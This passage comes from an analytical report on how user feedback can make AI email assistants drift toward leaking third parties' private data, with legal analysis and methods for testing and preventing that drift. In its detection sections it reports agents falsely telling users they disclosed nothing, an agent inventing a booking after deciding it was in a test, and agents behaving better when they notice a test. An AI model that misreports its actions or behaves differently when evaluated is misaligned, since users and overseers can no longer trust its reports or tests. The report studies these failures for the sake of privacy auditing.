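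The words "where appropriate" give the controller wide discretion, and a firm that has decided an assistant is low-risk does not have to do the assessment. Article 35 does require a review when the risk changes. If an assistant started to disclose more, that would be a good reason for a review, but the firm would first have to notice the change.

### Rights that Daniel can use afterwards

People can use most of their individual rights only if they know that someone has their data. Article 14 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) covers data that a controller obtained from someone other than the data subject. The controller must tell the data subject who it is, what it will do with the data, what kinds of data it has, who may receive them and where they came from. It must do this within a month, and no later than the first disclosure if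 it plans to disclose the data to another recipient.

Legally, Daniel should have had this information by the time the client opened the email. But Article 14 requires general information, and the firm could provide most of it through a staff privacy notice saying that AI assistants read work email and help write to clients. Even a firm that complied fully would not have to alert Daniel to this message.

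The exceptions to the notice requirement exclude still more people. A controller need not give notice if the person already has the information, or if the law requires professional secrecy. It is also excused if notice would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing, though it must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. A company whose agents read thousands of mailboxes could plausibly argue that tracing everyone mentioned in them would take disproportionate effort. The exception therefore applies most easily to people who have no other way of finding out. This is sometimes the right result, as with the user preparing a court statement about an abusive man.

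The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organization uses people's information without their knowledge, and notes that this can stop them from exercising their rights. It adds that the duty of transparency applies even when the organization has no direct relationship with those people.

If Daniel does become suspicious, Article 15 gives him a fairly strong right of access. He can ask the firm for a copy of his data, and it normally has a month to reply. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU court held that people can generally demand the actual names of those who received their data, so Daniel could learn which client read about his illness. The firm may have to redact parts of the original email to protect the colleague who wrote it.

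Daniel can also object, under Article 21, to processing based on legitimate interests. The firm must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override his interests. He could object before anything goes wrong by telling his employer that its assistants may not discuss his absences with clients. If the firm made that a rule for the agent, his objection would shape the agent's behavior before it adapted to feedback. But he can object in advance only if he knows that the firm uses assistants, and he can object to the supplier's training only if he knows which supplier it is.

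Erasure works for emails, logs and notes that name him, but it works badly for trained models. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is still an open problem. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once the data are in a model.

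Even if the supplier erased every trace of Daniel's illness, the model could still tell clients about the next colleague who falls ill. It may have learned from Maria's ratings to disclose which colleague is ill, without retaining any facts about Daniel. His rights apply to data about him, which does not include a general tendency in the model.

Finally, Article 80 lets non-profit bodies act for data subjects. Under its first paragraph, Daniel can appoint one to complain to a regulator or go to court for him, but again he must know about the leak. The second paragraph allows EU countries to let such bodies act without anyone's mandate. In a 2022 case that a German consumer federation brought against Meta, the EU court confirmed that a group may do so without first identifying a particular victim, where national law permits it. This is the only provision on complaints that does not depend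 on Daniel. It is optional, though, and the UK government decided against adopting it in 2021. A group also needs evidence, and it will rarely have any when the leak is in a private email. It is more likely to challenge a company's published policy than its agents' messages.

### The Irish regulator and training on private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads GDPR supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On December 4, 2026, it published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, which deals directly with people like Daniel. The commission observed that people who write to someone with an AI agent are likely to know nothing about the agent or its potential access to their data.

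Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. They committed not to do so after the Data Protection Commission told them that it would seriously intrude on both users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. Several also promised not to train on special category data, the sensitive kinds that Article 9 covers, and talks on that subject continue. The regulator did not name the companies, but said it would act further if necessary to make sure they keep these commitments.

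This is the clearest example so far of data-protection law affecting an agent's feedback loop to the benefit of outsiders. It happened before the training, and the outsiders did not have to discover anything. A regulator's statement does not have the force of a court judgment, and promises need checking, but for this route the result is better than Daniel could have achieved by exercising any of his own rights.

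However, the statement covers only training, and an agent can adapt in other ways. Suppose Maria gives a thumbs-down to a draft that leaves out Daniel's illness. The commitments should apply if the supplier trains on that session, which includes the colleague's email. They may not apply if it trains on an invented example that teaches the same lesson, because no private communication enters the training data.

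If an agent's stored memory includes the note "Daniel was ill in March, client informed", that note is personal data about Daniel, so he can in principle demand access to it or have the firm delete it. But he has no right to see or erase the note "give clients the real reason for delays", because it contains nothing about him. That note could still cause dozens of disclosures about him and his colleagues. The same is true of an instruction an operator adds for all its users.

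The law still applies to every message resulting from such a note, and the firm still has to design its system properly. But the law does not give Daniel a say in the change. An operator that keeps its promise to the Irish regulator could therefore produce much the same drift by editing instructions. The regulator has said that it and its European counterparts will continue to assess other data-protection issues with agents, and these edits would be a sensible subject.

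### Rules still under discussion

The ICO is further along in asking questions about agents generally. Its *Next steps* describes the January report as early thinking that organizations should not read as a statement of what the ICO expects from them. On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that ten AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had also asked several organizations about cases in which agents bypassed protections. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

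The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on November 20. The call binds nobody, but according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the responses will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

The ICO's requests for evidence suggest what a code might require. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests, eight about transparency. One concerns summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did "and with whose data". Such a record could give Maria's firm its first measure of how often its assistants use information about people other than their users. Only three requests concern fairness and purpose limitation, but one of these is for real examples of how organizations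 judged whether a new purpose was compatible with the old one. If the code turned those examples into a standard, that standard could also apply to feedback.

EU lawmakers are considering changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarizes the European Commission's plan, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests, under certain conditions, to use personal data for training or operating AI systems. Data with identifying details replaced by codes would no longer count as personal data for a company that had no means of identifying the people described.

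Member states have been divided over the new clause on AI training and have changed course. In April 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported that their draft compromise explicitly opposed the clause, although the EU's data-protection authorities had accepted it with safeguards. In October, the member states agreed on a common position. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data but aims to make AI training easier. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb attacked the position as "digital expropriation" that creates large loopholes for AI companies.

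None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, has to negotiate with Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. On November 17, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes as planned. The item covered a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. This criticism applies directly to Daniel, a worker whose best tool is an access request. Depending on the final text, a broader legal basis for training could also give companies grounds to reopen the question that the Irish regulator considers closed.

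### The United States

American law offers outsiders much less. It has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so they rely mainly on wiretap laws, biometric privacy laws and state privacy claims. Lawsuits over AI note-takers, which join video meetings to record and transcribe them, show how far those claims reach.

In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in a federal court in California. He had no Otter account but had joined a Zoom call where someone else used its note-taker. Brewer alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent, used recordings to train its models, and left account holders to get everyone's permission. Federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees to it, while California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. In December 2025, Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies.AI under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act,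 which requires a company to obtain a written release before it collects a person's voiceprint. Cruz also had no account, and she alleges that the company's software analyzed her voice in a meeting without such a release.

At the end of 2025, both cases were at an early stage, and neither court had ruled on whether the allegations were true. Later rulings may have narrowed or ended the cases.

A central legal issue in wiretap cases like Brewer's is whether the software company is an eavesdropper or just supplies a tool, like the maker of a tape recorder. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let a similar claim proceed against Google over its AI for customer-service calls. The judge reasoned that Google's ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough at that stage. Other judges have required evidence that a company actually used the calls this way. What a supplier does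 with the data therefore affects its liability in both California and Ireland, and a binding promise not to train on the data would help it in both.

Daniel would probably lose any of these suits. Nobody recorded his voice, and he did not take part in the conversation about his illness. Maria received the email lawfully and let her assistant read it, so no one intercepted anything. The traditional American claim for publicizing private facts usually requires disclosure to many people, and telling one client is not enough. California's consumer privacy law covers employees of larger businesses, and Daniel could use it to ask what his employer holds about him. But its right to deletion applies only to information that a business collected *from* him, and individuals can sue under the law only over certain data breaches.

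One advantage of the American claims is that the statutes set the damages. California's wiretap law provides $5,000 for each violation, and Illinois's biometric law provides $1,000 or $5,000 depending on how culpable the company was. Class actions can multiply these sums by thousands of people, which gives lawyers a reason to look for violations that no single victim would pursue. Under the GDPR, someone who claims compensation has to show actual damage, which may be worth very little for an embarrassment like Daniel's. American law therefore puts strong pressure on companies that record people, but almost none on a company whose agent repeats what someone wrote about another person.

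### Whether enforcement would be enough

Many regulators think existing rules cover agents and companies need to follow them. Britain's data, competition, financial and communications regulators agreed in March 2026 that current rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply, according to Rijo. Daniel's case supports their view of what the rules require. Article 9 already forbids the message, the balancing test already includes his interests, and both apply even if nobody complains. The Irish regulator needed no new legislation to stop several companies from training on private messages.

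Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), argue that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an autonomous agent will do. This seems too strong for Daniel's case. Maria's firm may not be able to predict every email, but it can decide beforehand that its assistant will not tell clients about illnesses. The ICO's point that deployers choose how much risk to accept is a good reply to them here.

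The objection that Daniel never learns of the disclosure is harder to answer. Suppose an operator's agents leak information about 1,000 outsiders a year, 2% of them find out, and one in ten of those complains to a regulator. With these invented numbers, the regulator receives 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 complaints. Two complaints look like isolated mistakes, and the regulator has other work. Larger fines would not help much, because a company weighing its risks will multiply the fine by a tiny chance of getting caught.

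Regulators do not have to wait for complaints. Article 58 lets them demand information from companies and carry out audits, so they could require an operator to test what its agents disclose about people who are not its users. If they did this regularly, Daniel's ignorance would matter far less. The Irish case suggests that such intervention can work, but it concerned a plan that a few large companies had made and could describe. Leaks that arise gradually from thousands of corrections are much harder for a regulator to detect.

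Existing law therefore looks adequate for training on private mailboxes, if the commitments hold and the EU does not change the rules. It also forbids most of the individual disclosures it should, but these rarely come to light, so the problem there is mainly a lack of evidence. For changes to an agent's memory and instructions, the rights themselves are incomplete, because a note that names no one can change how the agent treats everyone in a mailbox. Better enforcement of the duty of protection by design could cover that note, but Daniel would still have no right to see it.

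## How drift could be detected

An operator's agents could drift for months while the operator sees only signs of improvement. In the invented model of one-sided complaints, complaints fell as leaks rose, so a falling complaint count is not evidence that agents are leaking less. Other figures that operators commonly watch have similar weaknesses.

### Numbers that stay healthy

Users mostly judge an agent by whether it finishes the job, but agents often leak information while finishing it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tests a system that plans who may receive which information before an agent acts. It found that most leaks occurred on steps where the agent completed its task. In AgentCIScope, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 99.3% of the tasks, more than any other agent, and leaked information in 93.7%.

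The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea saw the same pattern in a joint evaluation that involved no attackers. They tested three models on twelve routine tasks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one task, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands details about the supplier that the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the models always handled the order correctly but broke at least one data-handling rule every time.

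Standard safety tests may not help either, since they would have missed the loss of privacy in Goel and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Passing a test before release is also weak evidence of what happens afterwards. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites surveys of companies that test AI features before release. Roughly 42% to 52% of them had shipped a feature in the past year that passed its tests and later failed in use. These figures cover failures of all kinds, and don't show how many involved privacy.

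Detecting drift requires checking what the agent did, because its own account can be false. *AgentTell* (2026) recorded 4,663 browser sessions in which an agent leaked a secret through its behavior on a website. In 34.5% of them, the agent then told the user it had disclosed no personal details. In one case, Claude opened a website's guide for Premium subscribers, which revealed the user's plan to the site, and then told the user it had used this information only internally.

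### A test that separates users from everyone else

A better test would run the agent on a fixed set of scenarios before and after each adaptation. The scenarios have to stay out of the agent's training data and memory, because an agent that has practiced on the test can improve its score without behaving better anywhere else.

The tester would write the scenarios in pairs that differ only in whom the information is about. In one pair, a client asks why a project is late, and the files show that either Maria or Daniel has had surgery, depending on the version. The recipient, the wording and the seriousness of the illness stay the same. Both disclosures must count as leaks under norms written down beforehand. Maria is free to tell a client about her own surgery, so to make that disclosure a leak, both versions could include the same note from a manager asking the team to keep the news inside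 the firm.

Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked, which is a sensible way to build a difficult benchmark. A tester who kept only scenarios on which the original version of the agent had leaked could miss real drift. Some of those leaks would be chance events that a second run would not repeat, so any later version would seem to have improved. Very difficult scenarios can also hide drift, because an agent that leaks in nearly all of them has little room to get worse.

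Let *O* be the share of scenarios in which the agent leaks about someone else, and *U* the share in which it leaks about the user. With 0 for the version before adaptation and 1 for the version after it, the measure is:

*D* = (*O*₁ − *O*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

The numbers below are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks about others | 12% | 21% | +9 points |
| Leaks about the user | 11% | 12% | +1 point |
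| Difference (*D*) | | | +8 points |

This agent has become careless almost only with other people's information. If leaks about the user had also risen by nine points, to 20%, *D* would be zero, and a general loss of privacy skill would be the likelier explanation. Daniel would be no better off, since the agent would still leak about people like him in 21% of the scenarios. *D* helps to explain a rise in leaks but doesn't measure how bad it is, so the operator needs to watch *O* as well.

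*D* is also harder to interpret when the two rates start far apart. If leaks about others rise from 20% to 30% and leaks about the user rise from 10% to 15%, both rates grow by half, but *D* is 5 points. Pairs that start at similar rates, as in the table, mostly avoid this problem.

### Counting what the agent leaves out

An agent that writes nothing never leaks. Each pair therefore needs a companion pair in which the task requires the information and the norms allow the agent to share it. For example, a manager who has to arrange cover asks who is away. The tester counts an omission whenever the agent withholds the answer. Together, leaks and omissions separate several explanations that leaks alone would confuse:

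| Leaks about others | Leaks about the user | Omissions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Down, mainly about others | Push toward sharing other people's information |
| Up | Up | Down | More openness about everyone |
| Up | Up | Up | Worse judgment in general |
| Down | Down | Up | More caution about everyone |

These patterns are only clues. An agent might leak more about others without any pressure from users, for instance because it has become worse at recognizing whom a document concerns.

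Failed tasks can also make an agent look safe. Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked. When Korea ran the six scenarios it had designed, this happened for 19.1% of one model's safety criteria. One agent had to summarize software issues without repeating the secrets in them, but read only their titles. The AI judge called this an effective protective measure, while the human reviewer decided that the run had not tested whether the agent could remove secrets. If an adapted agent fails more often, a tester who doesn't count such cases separately could wrongly conclude that it has become more careful with private information.

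### How many scenarios the test needs

Chance alone will make two runs of the same agent differ. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and a test with 80% power detects a real change of a given size four times in five. Suppose a tester wants to detect a rise in leaks from *p*₀ = 10% to *p*₁ = 15%, and gives each version its own independent scenarios. With *p̄* as the average of the two rates, the number needed for each version is:

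*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² ≈ 690

The denominator is the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many scenarios.

The tester needs fewer scenarios if both versions run on the same ones, because scenarios where both versions leak, or neither does, add no noise to the comparison. If the new version starts to leak in 7% of the scenarios and stops leaking in 2%, leaks still rise by five percentage points, but the tester needs only about 280 scenarios.

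Measuring *D* requires a larger sample, since the changes in *O* and *U* both contain noise. Suppose leaks about the user stay at 10%, with 2% of scenarios starting to leak and another 2% stopping. The tester then needs about 400 pairs if both versions run on the same pairs, or about 1,250 pairs per version if each runs on different ones. These figures assume that chance affects the two halves of a pair independently.

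Reusing scenarios helps only if an agent behaves fairly consistently on them. Guo and colleagues ran each task five times. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code leaked in 49.4% of tasks on the first run and in 68.7% of tasks on at least one of the five runs, so the same version would often behave differently on the same task. Running each scenario several times and averaging the results gives a steadier comparison.

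Similar scenarios also provide less information than their number suggests, so a tester who needs 400 independent pairs can't get them by rewording 50. AgentCIScope's 936 tasks are variants of 212 underlying cases, but Guo and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals as if all 936 were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Operators will also want to look at the results before the test is over. If a tester checks an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Sequential tests solve this problem, and some of them work like a series of bets. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each scenario that the new version will leak more than the old one. If the versions behave alike, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the tester's money ever reaches $20 is at most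 5%. The tester can therefore check after every scenario and raise an alarm as soon as the money reaches $20.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies this approach to scores of a model's behavior. It adds a tolerance, so auditors can ignore changes too small to matter. Under fairly weak assumptions, the test will eventually detect any larger change if the auditor keeps sampling. It usually needs fewer scenarios than a fixed-size test to detect a big change, but may need more to detect a small one.

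### Many small updates

Suppose an operator accepts any update that raises leaks about others by no more than one point, and each of twenty updates raises them by half a point. Every update passes, but together they raise leaks by ten points.

Regulators of medical software face the same problem when manufacturers keep modifying a product. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a series of models that gradually became worse, though each looked acceptable compared with the one before. A policy that compared each new model only with the most recently approved one consistently allowed the decline, while policies that compared it with every previously approved model limited the decline.

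Testers should therefore compare each new version of an agent with the original as well as with the previous version. Comparing with the original also makes slow drift easier to measure. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% would take about 58,000 independent scenarios per version, but ten increases of that size add up to a rise from 10% to 15%, which takes about 690 scenarios to detect.

Comparing the agent with its previous version is still useful because it helps to show which update weakened privacy. It can also catch a decline that a comparison with the original version would miss. If leaks about others fall from 12% to 6% over a year and one update then raises them to 11%, the agent still leaks less than the original but more than the previous version.

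The operator has to save the original agent's instructions, memory and tools along with the model. If another company supplies the model and withdraws it, the operator will have only the saved outputs to compare with, so it should run the original agent many times while the model is still available.

### Checking real messages

Invented scenarios may miss what people actually ask agents to do, so an operator also needs to check some real traffic, including more than the final answers. Lahjouji and Colaco write that an agent can also leak information through its queries, the results it retrieves, the data it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, and what it writes to memory. If Maria's assistant searches the web for Daniel's full name and the name of his medicine, it has disclosed his illness to the search company, even if the email to the client never mentions it.

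Auditors need to check an agent's memory because information can reappear long after the conversation it came from. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini would put stored facts into emails to other people when the current conversation had not mentioned them. Gemini leaked 71% of the facts at least once. Most of the facts were about the user, but some were the names of family members. An auditor who read only the conversation before each email would not have known where these details came from.

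Random sampling is a slow way to find rare leaks. If an auditor reads 1,000 random messages and finds no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At a company whose agents send a million messages a day, that would mean about 3,000 leaks daily. The auditor can search more efficiently by concentrating on messages that go to outsiders and name someone other than the sender or recipient. If these make up 5% of the traffic and contain nearly all the leaks, each one is about twenty times as likely to contain a leak as a message picked at random. The auditor would still sample some of the rest, because an email can reveal who is ill without naming anyone.

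A clear rise in real leaks may come from a change in the agent or a change in its work, perhaps because users have started to give it more tasks involving colleagues. An operator could separate these explanations by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the original version. If leaks rise equally in both groups, the work has probably changed, but if they rise only among users of the adapted version, adaptation is the likely cause.

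#### Tracing the change to feedback

Drift, by definition, results from principals' feedback, so the auditor also needs to find out what caused the change. This is easiest with stored notes. If the operator logs which notes the agent loaded for each task, the auditor can remove the note "give clients the real reason for delays", rerun the task several times, and see whether the email still mentions Daniel's illness. The same method works for instructions. The log should also link each note or instruction to the complaint behind it and record whether anyone approved the change.

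To test whether complaints about omissions caused drift during training, the operator could train a second copy of the model on the same data without those complaints, then run both copies on the paired scenarios. If *D* rises only in the copy that learned from the complaints, they are the likely cause. This is expensive for a large model, although the operator could first try it on a smaller one. The operator also has to plan ahead by recording what each complaint was about, because a total count of thumbs-down ratings wouldn't show which ones to leave out.

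#### The privacy cost of looking

When an auditor reads the email about Daniel, one more stranger learns that he is ill. Tamber and colleagues used invented scenarios for PrivacyAlign partly because they think collecting and sharing real privacy-sensitive agent interactions would itself violate privacy. An audit doesn't have to publish anything, but the auditor still reads private information. If an auditor reads 1,000 messages a week and one in ten contains something private about an absent person, the audit exposes about 5,000 private details a year about the people it is meant to protect, who never agreed to it.

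An operator can reduce this exposure by running an AI judge inside the system that already holds the messages and releasing only totals. People would then read a much smaller sample, with names removed where possible, and delete it soon afterwards. They could check most of the judge's work on invented scenarios. In a small office, even a weekly total of "one health leak" may identify Daniel if he was the only person off sick. The operator should therefore combine results across many offices or add a little random noise.

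Audits can still be justified despite this drawback, because without them the operator may never notice leaks that reveal far more people's information to recipients who have no duty to keep it confidential. But the drawback is a good reason to test mostly on invented scenarios and to use real messages mainly to check that those scenarios are realistic.

### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody can read thousands of agent sessions by hand, so an AI judge will usually decide what counts as a leak. Such judges are fairly reliable when they have specific questions to answer. Baek and colleagues used factual criteria such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" and had the judge check what the agent actually sent. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Guo and colleagues also told their judge in advance which facts to protect.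 In a sample of 50 tasks, they found 92% agreement on whether a task contained a leak (kappa = 0.83).

Judges do much worse when they have to work out the norms themselves. On PrivacyAlign's scenarios, leading models agreed with each other about omissions with an average kappa of only 0.25, which rose to 0.44 when they could read people's annotations. They agreed more about leaks, but still only moderately without the annotations. A tester should therefore write down beforehand, for each scenario, which facts the agent must withhold and which it must pass on.

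Some errors affect *D* less than they affect the leak rates. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean messages. A true leak rate *p* is then measured as 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*. The false alarms cancel out when the tester subtracts one rate from another, so the 8-point difference in the example shrinks to 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 points. But if the judge catches only 70% of leaks about others, *D* falls to 5 points. This is realistic because the models that Hussain and colleagues tested often failed to name everyone a document concerned.

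If the judge changes between versions, a stricter one could create an apparent rise in leaks, and a more lenient one could hide a real rise. The same frozen judge should score outputs from both versions, with the version labels hidden. If the tester has to replace the judge, the new one should rescore the old outputs too.

### Agents that notice the test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in real use. Baek and colleagues rarely saw agents say that they were in a simulation, and only in a flight-booking task with a complicated website. Some of these agents then acted differently. When the booking site wouldn't open, one decided that this was a "demo/test environment", invented a reservation and added the flights to the calendar. Agents may also notice a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often they notice.

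Comparing two versions of an agent may still reveal drift if both become more careful to the same degree when tested. A new version that is better at recognizing tests is a greater danger, because it could leak less in the test scenarios but more in Maria's office. Using realistic files and tools in the tests helps reduce this risk, as does comparing the results with audited traffic. If test scores improve while real leaks increase, the operator should suspect that the test is unreliable.

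Small differences in how a test is built also affect its results. The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and used the same models, but built their test systems separately. On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. A gap that size could easily hide an 8-point difference, so a tester has to run both versions of an agent in the same setup.

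### A shared list of privacy risks

Operators have no common standard for such tests. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes an early attempt at one by MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks. On October 1, 2026, the consortium published the first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy, which sorts the ways agents can mishandle personal information into 25 types across five domains. The draft also sets out a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm. It is open for comment, and MLCommons aims to build benchmarks on it in 2027.

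The method for tracing incidents could help detect drift if investigators followed the trigger back to the feedback that had changed the agent. Rijo reports that the working group wants agents to use only the data necessary to fulfill what the user intended. This goal is less helpful to Daniel, because if Maria wants the client to have the full story, his illness is arguably necessary. A benchmark that judged disclosures only by users' intentions could therefore pass an agent that had drifted in the way users' complaints encourage. MLCommons could avoid this by judging disclosures about other people by the norms of their context and reporting those results separately. This would take little extra work, since whoever writes a scenario already knows whom each fact is about.

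## How drift could be prevented

A test detects drift only after the agent has changed and, often, has already told outsiders about people like Daniel. An operator can also act earlier, at several points between Maria's complaint and the next email to a client.

### Limiting what a complaint can change

When Maria tells her assistant to stop being evasive, it may save the note "give clients the real reason for delays", which covers everyone she works with. An operator could build the assistant so that a correction loosens only the rules about the person who made it. The assistant would then save "if Maria causes a delay, give clients the real reason". Maria could still teach it to put the new date first or to apologize only once, since neither reveals anything about Daniel.

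Privacy settings have so far been developed around the user's choices. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) examined the documented controls of 30 AI products and drew up a taxonomy of the choices users should have, such as what an agent may collect and which decisions it may make alone. Under the taxonomy, a company may train on collected data if the user explicitly allows it, so Maria could allow training on the email about Daniel. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) come closer to what Daniel needs in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, where they recommend that permissions specify people as well as resources. In their example, access to a shared calendar does not give an agent the authority to cancel someone else's meeting.

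A shared calendar also shows how hard it is to sort information by person. Suppose Maria and her brother put this entry in the family calendar: "Thursday 2–4, genetic counseling, both of us." A client asks for a call at that time, and the assistant replies only that Maria is unavailable. The client takes offense, so Maria tells the assistant, "Just say why I'm busy."

| Fact in the entry | Whom it is about | Effect of Maria's complaint |
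|---|---|---|
| Maria is busy from 2 to 4 | Maria | The assistant may share it |
| Maria has a medical appointment | Maria | The assistant may share it |
| Her brother will be there too | Her brother | None |
| The appointment is for genetic counseling | Maria, her brother and probably their parents | None |

From now on, the assistant can tell clients that Maria has a medical appointment. The counseling in the last row is a harder case. It is part of her own life, but a hereditary illness in the family also concerns her brother, so her complaint doesn't change the assistant's default. She can still mention the counseling herself, or tell the assistant to mention it in a particular message, because the restriction applies only to what the assistant learns from her complaints.

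The method fails if the assistant gets the second column wrong. The calendar belongs to Maria's account, so a system that always treats the user as the data subject, as ARIEL does, would file all four facts under her name, and her complaint would release them all. The models that Hussain and colleagues tested often failed to name everyone whom shared data exposed, but scoping a complaint usually requires only deciding whether a fact is about Maria alone, which is easier. If that is unclear, her complaint changes nothing. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant preserve its uncertainty about whose information it has, instead of merging everything into one user's profile. IDP-Bench contained only shared data, so it doesn't measure how well models tell shared data from data about one person. An assistant that called everything shared would ignore Maria's complaints about her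 own information.

A test case in *PrivacyFlow* contains the kind of record such a system needs. A mother, Laura Evans, uses an agent while arranging school support for her son Leo. For each protected fact, the case lists everyone who may receive it. Only Leo's occupational therapist may learn of his second diagnosis, nobody may learn of his suspension from his last school, and only Laura's lawyer may learn of her divorce. Scoped feedback would need one more entry for each fact, naming who may change the list. Laura could reasonably add people to the list for her divorce, though the divorce also involves her husband. As Leo's parent, she can also make many decisions for him, which Maria can't do for Daniel.

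These labels have to stay attached to the information when one agent passes it to another. Kochar and colleagues built prototypes that attach a user's preferences to each message between agents, using a general-purpose field because the common protocols have no field for preferences. An operator could record whom the information is about in the same way. But a label works only if the systems that receive it follow it. In one prototype, cooperating websites stopped logging an agent's searches, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed.

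Someone must be able to loosen the agent's rules about Daniel. If users could only make the agent more discreet about others, then in the invented model of one-sided complaints it would end up at *t* = 0, where all 200 mistakes are omissions. Daniel could loosen the rules himself, or someone other than Maria could review her claim that "we always say who's out". Either option slows the agent's learning and takes someone's time.

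Even when feedback concerns only the user's own information, the agent will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from it. On *CIDER*, the best model correctly predicted about 72% of a person's disclosure decisions after seeing that person's choices in six earlier scenarios, compared with about half for always answering yes. But mistakes about Maria's own information are easier to tolerate because they harm her and she can correct them.

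### A price for leaks or a limit on them

A program can sort notes and instructions by the person they concern before saving them, but a rating isn't labeled that way. If an operator trains the model on Maria's thumbs-down, the training objective has to protect absent third parties.

The simplest approach puts a price on leaks. Let *U* be the agent's average usefulness to users, on a scale from 0 to 100, and *L* the percentage of test messages in which it leaks something about an absent person. Training then maximizes *U* − *wL*, where the weight *w* is fixed. With invented numbers and *w* = 1, three possible versions of an agent would score as follows:

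| Version | Usefulness *U* | Leaks *L* | *U* − *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1% | 69 |
| B | 76 | 4% | 72 |
| C | 80 | 9% | 71 |

Training would choose B. Suppose users come to like detailed answers more, and C's usefulness rises to 83. C then scores 74, and training would choose it instead. The leak rate more than doubles, although nobody has changed the weight.

A constraint avoids this by maximizing usefulness only among versions whose leak rate is at or below a limit. With a limit of 2%, training selects A both before and after users' tastes change. The limit lowers usefulness by six points before the change and thirteen after it.

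*PrivAct* (2026), a method for training agents to protect privacy, also addresses a flaw in weighted rewards, which let a model make up for a small leak with a large gain in helpfulness. It rewards helpfulness only when a reply leaks nothing, which is stricter than a limit on the average. The penalty for other replies depends on the share of protected information they reveal, raised to a power below 1, so even small leaks are penalized heavily. With a power of one half, for instance, revealing a quarter of the information brings half the penalty for revealing all of it.

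Fixed weights can still work if the reward separates good disclosures from bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training that penalized a model for inappropriate disclosures and rewarded it for appropriate ones. On PrivacyLens, the model leaked less after this training than when the researchers only prompted it to reason about contextual integrity, and it was at least as helpful. Maria's thumbs-up can reward a leak, which earned nothing in this training.

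#### How the price adjusts

An operator who prefers a limit can train with a Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimization under constraints. For a limit *c*, it combines both goals in one expression:

ℒ(*θ*, *λ*) = *U*(*θ*) − *λ*(*L*(*θ*) − *c*), with *λ* ≥ 0

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and the multiplier *λ* is the current price of a leak. Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts *θ* to increase ℒ, then measures the leaks again and updates the price:

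*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*L*(*θ*) − *c*))

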